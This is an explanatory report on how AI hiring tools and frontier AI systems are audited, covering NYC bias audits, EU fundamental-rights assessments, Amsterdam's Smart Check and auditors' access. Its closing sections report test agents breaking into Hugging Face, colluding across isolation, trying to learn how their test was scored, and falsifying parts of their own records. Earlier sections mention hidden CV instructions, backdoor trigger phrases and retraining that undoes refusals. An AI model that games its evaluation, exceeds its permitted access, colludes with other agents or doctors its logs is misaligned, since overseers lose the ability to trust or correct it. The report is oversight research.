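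Much of the data behind these figures was poor. In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants, and sometimes those applicants far outnumbered the rest. About one report in six used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In at least one case the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, which tends to produce ratios near 1 whatever the tool does.

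Auditors applied the formula inconsistently. It divides a group's rate by the highest rate, so the result cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules also let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Such omissions removed a fifth of the ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection, most of them for Indigenous groups.

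*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers responded to the law by avoiding AI hiring tools. It is hard to know whether applicants benefited, since employers don't have to publish bias audits of their human recruiters.

### What auditors and enforcers ran into

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts in the second half of 2023, and the most common practical complaint was about access to data. The law places the duty on the employer, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the records. Auditors said that some vendors resisted and that confidentiality agreements hindered access. In the running example, the city would be liable for an audit that could not be done without its supplier's cooperation.

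Auditors had a great deal of freedom in how they used the data they obtained. One told the researchers that a bad-faith auditor could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". The rules forbid auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex, but some inferred them from names, and one client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let an employer exclude periods of its history if it discloses the choice, and let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

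The interviewees saw some benefits. One said clients had started to think about responsible AI and now had a single document describing their system. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, reporting on the same project, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. The interviews date from the law's first six months, when some problems were to be expected, so the later evidence on enforcement carries more weight.

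That evidence comes from the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, who published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 cases of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Both teams applied the same law, so the difference must come from how they checked.

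The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to a summary of the findings on 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Complaint-based enforcement is badly suited to such cases because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

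### The unit, the error that matters, the interval and the opinion

New York's rules let an employer rely on data pooled from other employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data, if any, came from the employer that posted it. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying results. If one employer passes on the top quarter of its applicants and another passes on the top half, a ratio calculated from their pooled data describes neither employer. An audit of a hiring tool should therefore cover the product as one employer has set it up, including its cut-off. Audits with other purposes need a different scope, and proposals for auditing frontier developers cover the whole company.

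Researchers, too, are often unclear about which unit they are auditing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and reviewed the 58 that covered audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. One of the 58 claimed to audit systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only the model. Most had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Aviation, which the paper uses for comparison, requires both for audits of integrated systems. The review is better evidence about research than about commercial audits like New York's, because about two-thirds of the documents propose a method rather than apply an existing one, and the search ended in 2024.

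Accountants call an error material if it is large enough to change a reader's decision. Whether a miscount is material depends on the size of the pool. With 250 women in the example, one miscounted woman hardly moves the ratio. But if the assistant advances 12 of 40 men and 5 of 25 women, the ratio is 0.67, and advancing one more woman would raise it to exactly 0.80. A standard could require the auditor to state how many wrong records would move the result across the threshold. This takes a minute to work out and lets readers see when a single error could change the result.

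Local Law 144 requires an audit within the year before a tool's use. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up reports in 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. A yearly audit should require new data, and the city would also want a new audit whenever the supplier changes the underlying model or the city changes its cut-off.

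The law prescribes no opinion at all, and companies have supplied their own. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants was missing. Financial auditors have four defined types of opinion, including a disclaimer, in which they explain why they can give none. That would have been the honest result for an audit with most of its data missing. (The EU's rules for auditing large online platforms also define a set of outcomes.)

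### Narrow criteria or broad ones?

Lam and colleagues warn that an audit has no force if its criteria are too broad and becomes a checklist if they are too restrictive. Two auditors applying narrow criteria should, however, reach the same answer. New York's experience with a one-line formula suggests that even this consistency takes more detailed rules than lawmakers expect.

A pass mark would help less than it seems to. If the law required a ratio of 0.8, the supplier could reach exactly 0.80 by having the assistant add 15 women to the bottom of the officer's list, where an officer who stops reading after twenty names would never see them.

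Lam and colleagues' own criteria go beyond the law. Eight of the fourteen concern the ratios and the data behind them. Three concern governance, such as whether somebody is accountable for bias and has enough influence to change the product. The last three concern whether the auditee has assessed the risks soundly, and the answer can also improve the measurement. Lam and colleagues give the example of a tool whose users mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor who learns this from the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the ratios, who can ask whether the metric accounts for it. In the city's case, accounting for it would mean calculating a ratio for the first twenty names.

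But two competent auditors can disagree about whether a risk assessment is sound. An employer that wants to do only the legal minimum can hire a firm that calculates the ratios and examines nothing else.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* proposes a method intended to make such judgements more uniform. The method consists of a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, a rubric that defines levels of good practice, and a report template. The researchers tried it on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing resources, and also interviewed experienced practitioners. The method worked in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. These results are encouraging, but the researchers ran both trials themselves, so the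 trials don't show whether an unconnected firm using the same rubric would give the same ratings. The researchers also want larger and longer studies.

Narrow criteria suit whatever regulators will enforce and buyers will compare, such as counts, dates, versions and formulas. Auditors need judgement to decide whether the formula fits the way people use the tool, and a standard can at least require them to give reasons. No rule could specify in advance how far down a list each employer's staff will read. But once an auditor has found that the city's officer stops at twenty names, anyone with the list and the applicant counts can redo the calculation.

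## What would a standard for fundamental-rights impact assessments have to specify?

A fundamental-rights impact assessment takes place before the city's hiring assistant ranks any applicants. An auditor can later count the women the assistant kept from the officer, but at this stage the city has few figures and must reason about what could happen to whom. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act lists what the assessment must cover. Public bodies across the EU will have to follow that list, so any European standard will probably build on it.

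### Who has to assess, and from when

Article 27 applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. The supplier has a separate duty, conformity assessment, to show that the product meets the Act's requirements. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess every high-risk use listed in the Act's Annex III except critical infrastructure. Any company that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance must also do an assessment. Hiring is on the list, so the city is covered. A supermarket that bought the same assistant would not be covered, although its applicants could suffer the same harm.

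The duty would have started in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. But if they are intended for public authorities, suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A city that buys such an assistant in 2027 might therefore have no duty to assess it for almost three years. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary from a European civil-society group, warns that suppliers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market before the cut-off.

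Deployers will have to use an official template. The Commission's AI Office published a draft on 16 November 2026 that turns Article 27 into questions, following its structure. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is recruiting deployers to try it on their own systems.

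### The elements, filled in for the city

Article 27 first requires the deployer to describe the process in which it will use the system. The city could usefully write that the assistant ranks every application, and that the officer reads from the top and usually stops after about twenty names. It would be less useful to write that the assistant "supports" the officer's decision, since that would be true of almost any arrangement.

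The next items are the period and frequency of use. If the city signs a two-year contract and expects 6,000 applications a year, an error that affects 1% of applicants would reach 120 people. Frequency also matters because the same assistant would process every application from someone who applies for five city jobs, and it would probably repeat the same mistake, whereas five human readers might make different ones.

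The third element is the categories of people the system is likely to affect. The city's list should include older applicants, people with gaps in their work history, and people with foreign degrees. It should also include combinations of these, since an older woman with a foreign degree may do worse than the figures for any one group suggest. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines Article 27 with such overlapping disadvantages in mind, and also argues that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the AI Act identifies.

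For each group, the city must then describe the specific risks of harm, taking into account the information the supplier has to provide. The city can work out what to test and what to change if it writes, for example, that an applicant who stopped work for cancer treatment could fall below the twentieth name and lose an interview for a job she could do. Writing only "risk of bias" would be too vague to act on.

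The fifth element is human oversight that follows the supplier's instructions. The city might require the officer to read thirty randomly chosen applications per vacancy before she sees any ranks. It should also say how much time she has for this and whether she may overrule the assistant without asking anyone.

Finally, the city must set out what it will do if a harm occurs, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain. It might name a manager who can suspend the assistant, promise to re-rank the applicants for a vacancy by hand, and give rejected applicants an address for complaints and a deadline for an answer. This element of Article 27 covers only measures for when a risk materialises, and doesn't expressly require the city to prevent the harm or to explain why it decided to go ahead.

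The city sends its completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This only notifies the authority, so the city need not wait for an answer. The city must update the assessment if any element changes, for example if the officer starts reading only ten names.

### The overlap with data protection

The city will almost certainly also need a data-protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU law requires before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under the original Article 27, the rights assessment was to "complement" the DPIA. Under the 2026 amendment, the deployer may cite or copy relevant sections of the DPIA in the rights assessment.

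The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data-protection risks. ECNL is less concerned. It had recommended cross-references itself and points out that deployers must still assess the effect on rights before using a system.

Experience gives some support to EDRi's worry. A DPIA is already supposed to consider all rights, but in practice assessors pay limited attention to any right except data protection, according to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a guidance note for EU-funded researchers (Mantelero, 2026). A standard could let the city reuse facts from its DPIA, such as which records the assistant reads and who can see them, but still require separate reasoning for each right.

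The DPIA is stricter in two respects than the assessment Article 27 requires. A DPIA assessor must consider whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate, and must seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate. Article 27 mentions neither. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from Catalonia, has headings for both in its data-protection part.

### Three other designs

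The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024, a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessor first studies the context, including whether AI is an appropriate solution, then engages with the people affected, assesses the risks, and finally plans mitigations and remedies.

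ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard on AI impact assessments that an organisation can fit into its existing management procedures. It recommends when to assess, who should approve the result and what to document, including benefits and harms. It sets no requirements, and each organisation chooses its own thresholds for uses that need closer attention.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, compulsory for many automated decisions by federal departments, specifies much more. Officials complete a questionnaire with points assigned to each answer, and the share of possible risk points determines which of four levels the system falls into. Each level carries fixed duties, such as having a person make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The department must also publish the result.

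| Design | What it fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Six elements; assessment before first use; notice to the authority | How to rate risks; how much risk is acceptable; whether to consult anyone |
| HUDERIA | Four parts; the factors that make a risk serious | How deep to go; whom to consult; whether to proceed |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Topics for the procedure and the documents | Which rights to consider; thresholds; who approves |
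| Canada | Questions, points, levels, duties at each level, publication | How to answer the less factual questions; which safeguards suit the particular harm |

The Canadian design is the easiest to check, since two officials who give the same answers get the same impact level. HUDERIA most resembles how human-rights lawyers work, but two assessors could follow it faithfully and reach opposite conclusions.

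### How to rate severity and likelihood

Human-rights practitioners usually judge severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can put it right. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights advise organisations that cannot address every harm at once to start with the most severe. HUDERIA uses the same three factors and adds probability.

Mantelero's note arranges similar factors differently. The assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The rating combines likelihood (the probability of harm and the number of people exposed) with severity (the gravity of the harm and the difficulty of repairing it). *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a tool from Catalonia's data-protection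 authority that also rates four indicators for each right. Mantelero helped develop the Catalan method, so the similarity is not independent support for either method.

For the applicant who stopped work for cancer treatment, the city might rate the number of people exposed as medium and the probability of harm as high, because the assistant compares work histories. It might rate the gravity as high and the difficulty of repair as very high, because somebody else will have the job by the time she complains. The risk to equal treatment is then at least high, even if the risk to privacy is low.

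The note rightly uses no numeric scores, since the four levels have an order but nobody knows the distances between them. Suppose an assessor numbers them 1 to 4 and multiplies likelihood by severity. A risk with medium likelihood and high severity gets 2 × 3 = 6, and one with low likelihood and very high severity gets 1 × 4 = 4. If the assessor decides that "very high" deserves a 10, the second risk gets 10 and overtakes the first, even though nothing about the assistant has changed. Mantelero's method also has to combine the levels, and a table that does so contains value judgements too, but readers can see them and object.

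Before the city starts using the assistant, the probability ratings are partly guesswork. The city can improve them by running the assistant on last year's applications, without consequences for anyone, and checking the results for people with career gaps. A standard should require each rating to come with its evidence and the name of whoever gave it. It could also have two groups, such as personnel staff and former applicants, rate the risks separately and report where they differ.

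### Why lawyers object to netting

An assessor who scores equal treatment 4 and three other rights 1 each gets an average of 1.75, which rounds to "medium" and hides the one serious problem. Mantelero's method therefore doesn't average across rights. Many human-rights lawyers would object to averaging even if the arithmetic were sound, because rights belong to individuals. Neither better privacy for 5,000 applicants nor time saved by the personnel office helps the woman who lost her interview.

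Canada's tool allows a form of netting. Suppose that a system earns 55% of the possible risk points, which puts it in Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score:

55% × 0.85 = 46.75%

The system is now in Level II, where it may make decisions without direct human involvement. The mitigation points can come from consultation, data quality or privacy measures, so a department can remove the requirement for a human to make the decision partly through safeguards that have little to do with the main risk. However, the deduction rewards departments for safeguards they might otherwise skip, and its size is public and the same for everyone.

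Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a public body may limit a right only if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. European courts usually test proportionality in steps. The city would need a legitimate aim, such as filling jobs with few staff. The assistant would have to be suitable, meaning that it helps to find good candidates. It would also have to be necessary, meaning that no milder method works as well, such as first removing applicants who lack a compulsory licence. Even then, the burden on applicants must not be excessive in relation to the aim.

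The result can differ from a risk score in either direction. If the assistant picks candidates no better than a lottery, it fails the second step even if its risks are low. A system for allocating ambulances may carry very high risks and still be justified, because people would die without it.

The last step does resemble scoring, because it involves weighing. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, expressed this weighing as a formula in which judges grade an interference as light, moderate or serious. But a city reaches that step only after it has shown that the system works and that no milder measure would be enough, so saving staff time can't make up for failing an earlier step.

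A standard for these assessments should therefore include both exercises, because the city needs the ratings to decide which harms to deal with first and the proportionality test to decide whether to use the assistant.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, which it called Smart Check. Flagged applications weren't automatically rejected, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that obtained the code and had the city run further tests, reconstructs what happened in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

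The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and ethnic background. The city still tested it for bias, because other information can indirectly reveal them. It then tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and human experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients. The council objected to the project, but the city went ahead. The model's entry in the Dutch government's public register, on Overheid.nl, presented the analysis of bias as one of the pilot's advantages.

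Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

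The model disadvantaged non-Dutch citizens by the first three measures and Dutch citizens by the fourth. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups.

That choice is defensible, but if the city had made the second measure exactly equal, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been about 30% more likely to face investigation than a Dutch one. This is because the second measure equals the third multiplied by the share of the group that needed no investigation, which was about 53% for Dutch citizens and 40% for the others in these data (53 / 40 ≈ 1.3). Those shares are doubtful, because they depend on officials' judgements of who deserved investigation, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. When the groups differ in this way, no model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise all four measures. But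 a more accurate model can improve several of them together, so Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in saying that less bias by one definition always means more by another.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality among cases that had deserved investigation, and to other applicants among cases that had not. Before the correction, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tried to correct, grew.

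From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias came back in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model mostly led to more investigations, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old method. Some of this was avoidable, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients under the old method, and the threshold for a flag was probably too low. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but it is less clear that it would have removed the new bias.

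The city shelved the project in late November 2023. According to an *MIT Technology Review* article reprinted by the Pulitzer Center, officials had followed emerging best practices and still found the system neither fair nor effective. An ineffective system fails the suitability part of a proportionality test, so the city had sufficient reason to stop Smart Check even without the bias.

The pilot is evidence that careful assessment beforehand can't replace measurement in use. During the pilot, the model completely replaced the old method, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. A standard could prevent this gap. The city with the hiring assistant should keep ranking applicants by hand for some vacancies and write down before it starts which results would make it stop.

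### Objections to the whole approach

Critics complain that Article 27 lets organisations assess their own use of a system. A personnel office that has already paid for an assistant has little reason to conclude that it shouldn't use it. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights for public bodies, says the assessment should inform the decision to deploy, not justify it afterwards. Defenders of self-assessment usually reply that only the city knows how its officer works, and that an organisation that causes a harm should have to think about it first. Amsterdam stopped its own project because of evidence it had gathered itself. But it had set out to test fairness and was willing to publish, and a standard also has to work for cities that would do neither. The simplest safeguard is to require the assessment before the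 purchase and have someone outside the project sign it. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that enforce equality and other rights can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which may discourage the most superficial assessments.

The city also knows much less about the assistant than its developers do. The Act requires suppliers to provide information and lets the city rely on an impact assessment that the supplier has already done. This helps the city assess the software, but a supplier can't foresee that an officer will stop at twenty names. The supplier may also not know some of what the city needs, such as how the underlying model treats foreign degrees. Where the city can't find out, it should record the gap as a risk in its own right.

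The complaint about secrecy is partly out of date. ECNL notes that organisations don't publish their DPIAs, and Article 27 requires only a notice to the authority. But the Act's registration rules require public authorities to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, most of which is public. Private banks and insurers have no such duty. Organisations often cite confidentiality or security as reasons for not publishing more. Amsterdam's experience weakens that argument. The city gave journalists its code and documents, ran their tests on the personal data for them, and shared only the totals. This arrangement required some trust, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures.

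The objection about participation is the hardest to answer. Article 27 doesn't require the city to consult anyone, and the Act's preamble only suggests that deployers could involve affected groups where appropriate. Future applicants are hard to consult because they don't know yet that they will apply, and a handful of volunteers may not represent them. But the city can find former applicants, trade unions and disability groups without much trouble, and they are likely to know about harms that the personnel office has never considered.

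Consultation can also be timely and still change nothing, as in Amsterdam, where the people the council represented had no power to stop the pilot. A veto would go too far for most public decisions, since elected officials are accountable for those. A standard could instead require the city to consult before it signs a contract, when it is still easier to drop the project, and to answer each objection in writing. If Amsterdam's officials had been required to say what result would prove the council right, they would have had a test ready when the pilot began.

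## How much must an outside assessor be able to see?

City staff can ask the officer how far down the list she reads, but an outside assessor sees only what the city, the supplier and the company that trained the underlying model agree to show. Auditors who lack the access to use a standard's methods will produce weak audits, however good those methods are.

### Querying the system

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only enter inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which it picks its next word. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers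 information beyond the model itself, such as code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

Queries are enough to prove that a failure exists. If a hidden instruction in a CV puts a candidate at the top of the city's list, an assessor can show this without seeing the model's weights. Queries are also enough for comparisons, such as between pairs of invented applications that differ only in age. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and exposes fewer secrets than deeper access does.

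But queries can't prove that a failure doesn't exist. If 1,500 random tests find no failure, that only suggests failures are rare among applications like the ones tested. Somebody could tamper with the model's training so that one three-word phrase sends any CV to the top. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an assessor would have 125 trillion phrases to try, which would take about 4,000 years at a thousand a second.

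Casper and colleagues also object that an auditor who relies on queries can't study the parts of a system separately. If the assistant ignores hidden instructions, she can't tell whether the model resists them or a filter removes them. They also argue that asking a model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that limits on the number of queries can leave too few results for sound statistics.

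### Looking inside the model

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the model most strongly towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't change by tiny amounts. Even so, people developed some of the most effective attacks on commercial language models in early 2024 by using such methods on an openly available model and then trying the same text on the commercial one.

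Auditors can also look for hidden problems by training the model further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying ability often remains, and a small number of new training examples can bring it out. An auditor who can retrain the model can find out what it could do if someone stole it or removed its safeguards.

White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. If no program can work out a user's politics from the model's internal activity, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to match. An auditor could use the same method to test the supplier's claim that the assistant ignores applicants' ages. The claim would be in doubt if her program could read the ages from the assistant's internal activity, though a model may hold information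 that it doesn't use. Failure to read them would support the claim, but a better program might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect, and in 2024 nobody could analyse a large model thoroughly.

The city's auditor may never get this much access, because the supplier can't grant it for a model that belongs to another company. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. The city's auditor would then have to rely on another auditor's report, and would need to know how much that auditor saw.

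### Documents, data and staff

Some questions are about what people did, and an auditor can't answer them by querying or dissecting a model. Only the city's records show how many women the assistant passed on to the officer last year. The supplier's records should show whether it tests each update before release, and interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedure.

Records also improve the other tests by helping the auditor decide what to look for. If they show that the people who rated the training examples came from a narrow group, she knows which biases to check first. If the developer shares its own test results, she can spend her time on what it didn't test. But the developer writes most of these documents, so an auditor who relies on them alone may only be checking that they are consistent.

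Whether queries are "insufficient", the word Casper and colleagues use in their paper's title, therefore depends on the claim being audited. An auditor needs applicant records, but not the model's weights, to calculate New York's impact ratio. Confirming that a model can't help build a weapon requires the weights or something close to them. Casper and colleagues also conclude that audit reports must state what access the auditor had, and this applies to every audit. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same openness from evaluators who work inside AI companies.

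The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are too vague to describe an auditor's access. *Expanding External Access* classifies further training of a model as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do with the model.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine access with time and method. As the auditor sees more, she has to take less on trust:

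| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system, through queries, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states about its training and practices | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
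| AAL-3 | The inside of every model; training data; major decisions as the company makes them; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and sites at short notice | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

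The cost figures are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and even a short outside examination can reveal glaring gaps that a company has overlooked or does not want to disclose.

AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers, whose systems are the newest and therefore the least understood. One illustrative definition of a leading developer is a company that, within the past year, released a system no more than three months behind the best available. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and compares statistical signatures to check that the model she examined is the one customers use.

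The weak point of AAL-2 is the sample. Suppose a developer runs 40 internal systems, three of which lack proper monitoring, and the auditor examines ten at random. She has a 41% chance of missing all three. If the developer picks the ten, nobody can calculate that chance. The auditor should therefore state in an AAL-2 report who chose the sample.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 require tools that are not ready. One is compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips in order to detect undisclosed training. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared uses add up to 65 million, the auditor must find out whether the other 7 million were idle time, breakdowns or an undisclosed training run. At the lower levels, the auditor mostly has to accept the company's explanation. At AAL-3 she would need records that the company can't secretly alter, and at AAL-4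 she would also need proof that nobody has tampered with the chips.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Access has since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, but Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Employee-like access could support AAL-2 work, but reaching that level also depends on what the assessors check for themselves.

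### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company that built it. The developer may have dozens of models and show the auditor only the best-behaved one. The version the auditor tests may have different filters from the version customers use. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may cause harm once it has tools and can work for hours unsupervised. Safeguards on the public product also do little to prevent harm if thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected research server and run it without them.

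For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. A case from July 2026 supports them. Agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught this, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and that an audit of its public products would have missed.

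A whole-company audit still wouldn't show the city how the model treats foreign degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose audits only for frontier developers and expect separate assessments of particular uses.

### When should a conclusion expire?

Under this proposal, each certificate would name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they occur. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes from day to day. Information security and aviation already have certificates that depend on continued compliance.

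A material change is hard to define. Developers alter their systems so often that a strict rule would keep every certificate suspended most of the time, while a lax one would let small changes add up to a different product. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. A workable rule for the city might be to rerun a fixed set of test applications after every update, and to order a new audit if more than a few candidates move into or out of the top twenty.

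A conclusion can also become outdated while the system stays the same. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. When the methods improve, a new auditor may find an ability that the first one missed. Certificates should therefore have an expiry date, even if the system doesn't change.

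### What METR could see at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail. The three investigators spent six days there over three visits and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning.

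The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had detailed records of what the system had done but no query access, the opposite of a black-box auditor's position. The investigators could reconstruct events but not rerun them under different conditions to see what would have prevented them.

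METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. An outsider who could only query OpenAI's products would not have discovered any of this.

METR also checked how much of the evidence it had received, and its method is a good model for other auditors. On the first two visits it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could match only three of those to their authors. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, in which METR traced 93 of 100 messages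 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

The fuller set of records changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which affected about 7% of the transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, its report would have relied on a partial selection of records and missed the tampering.

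METR still had to leave much open. It could not rule out subtler falsification, and it relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign that they weren't. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. (OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report.)

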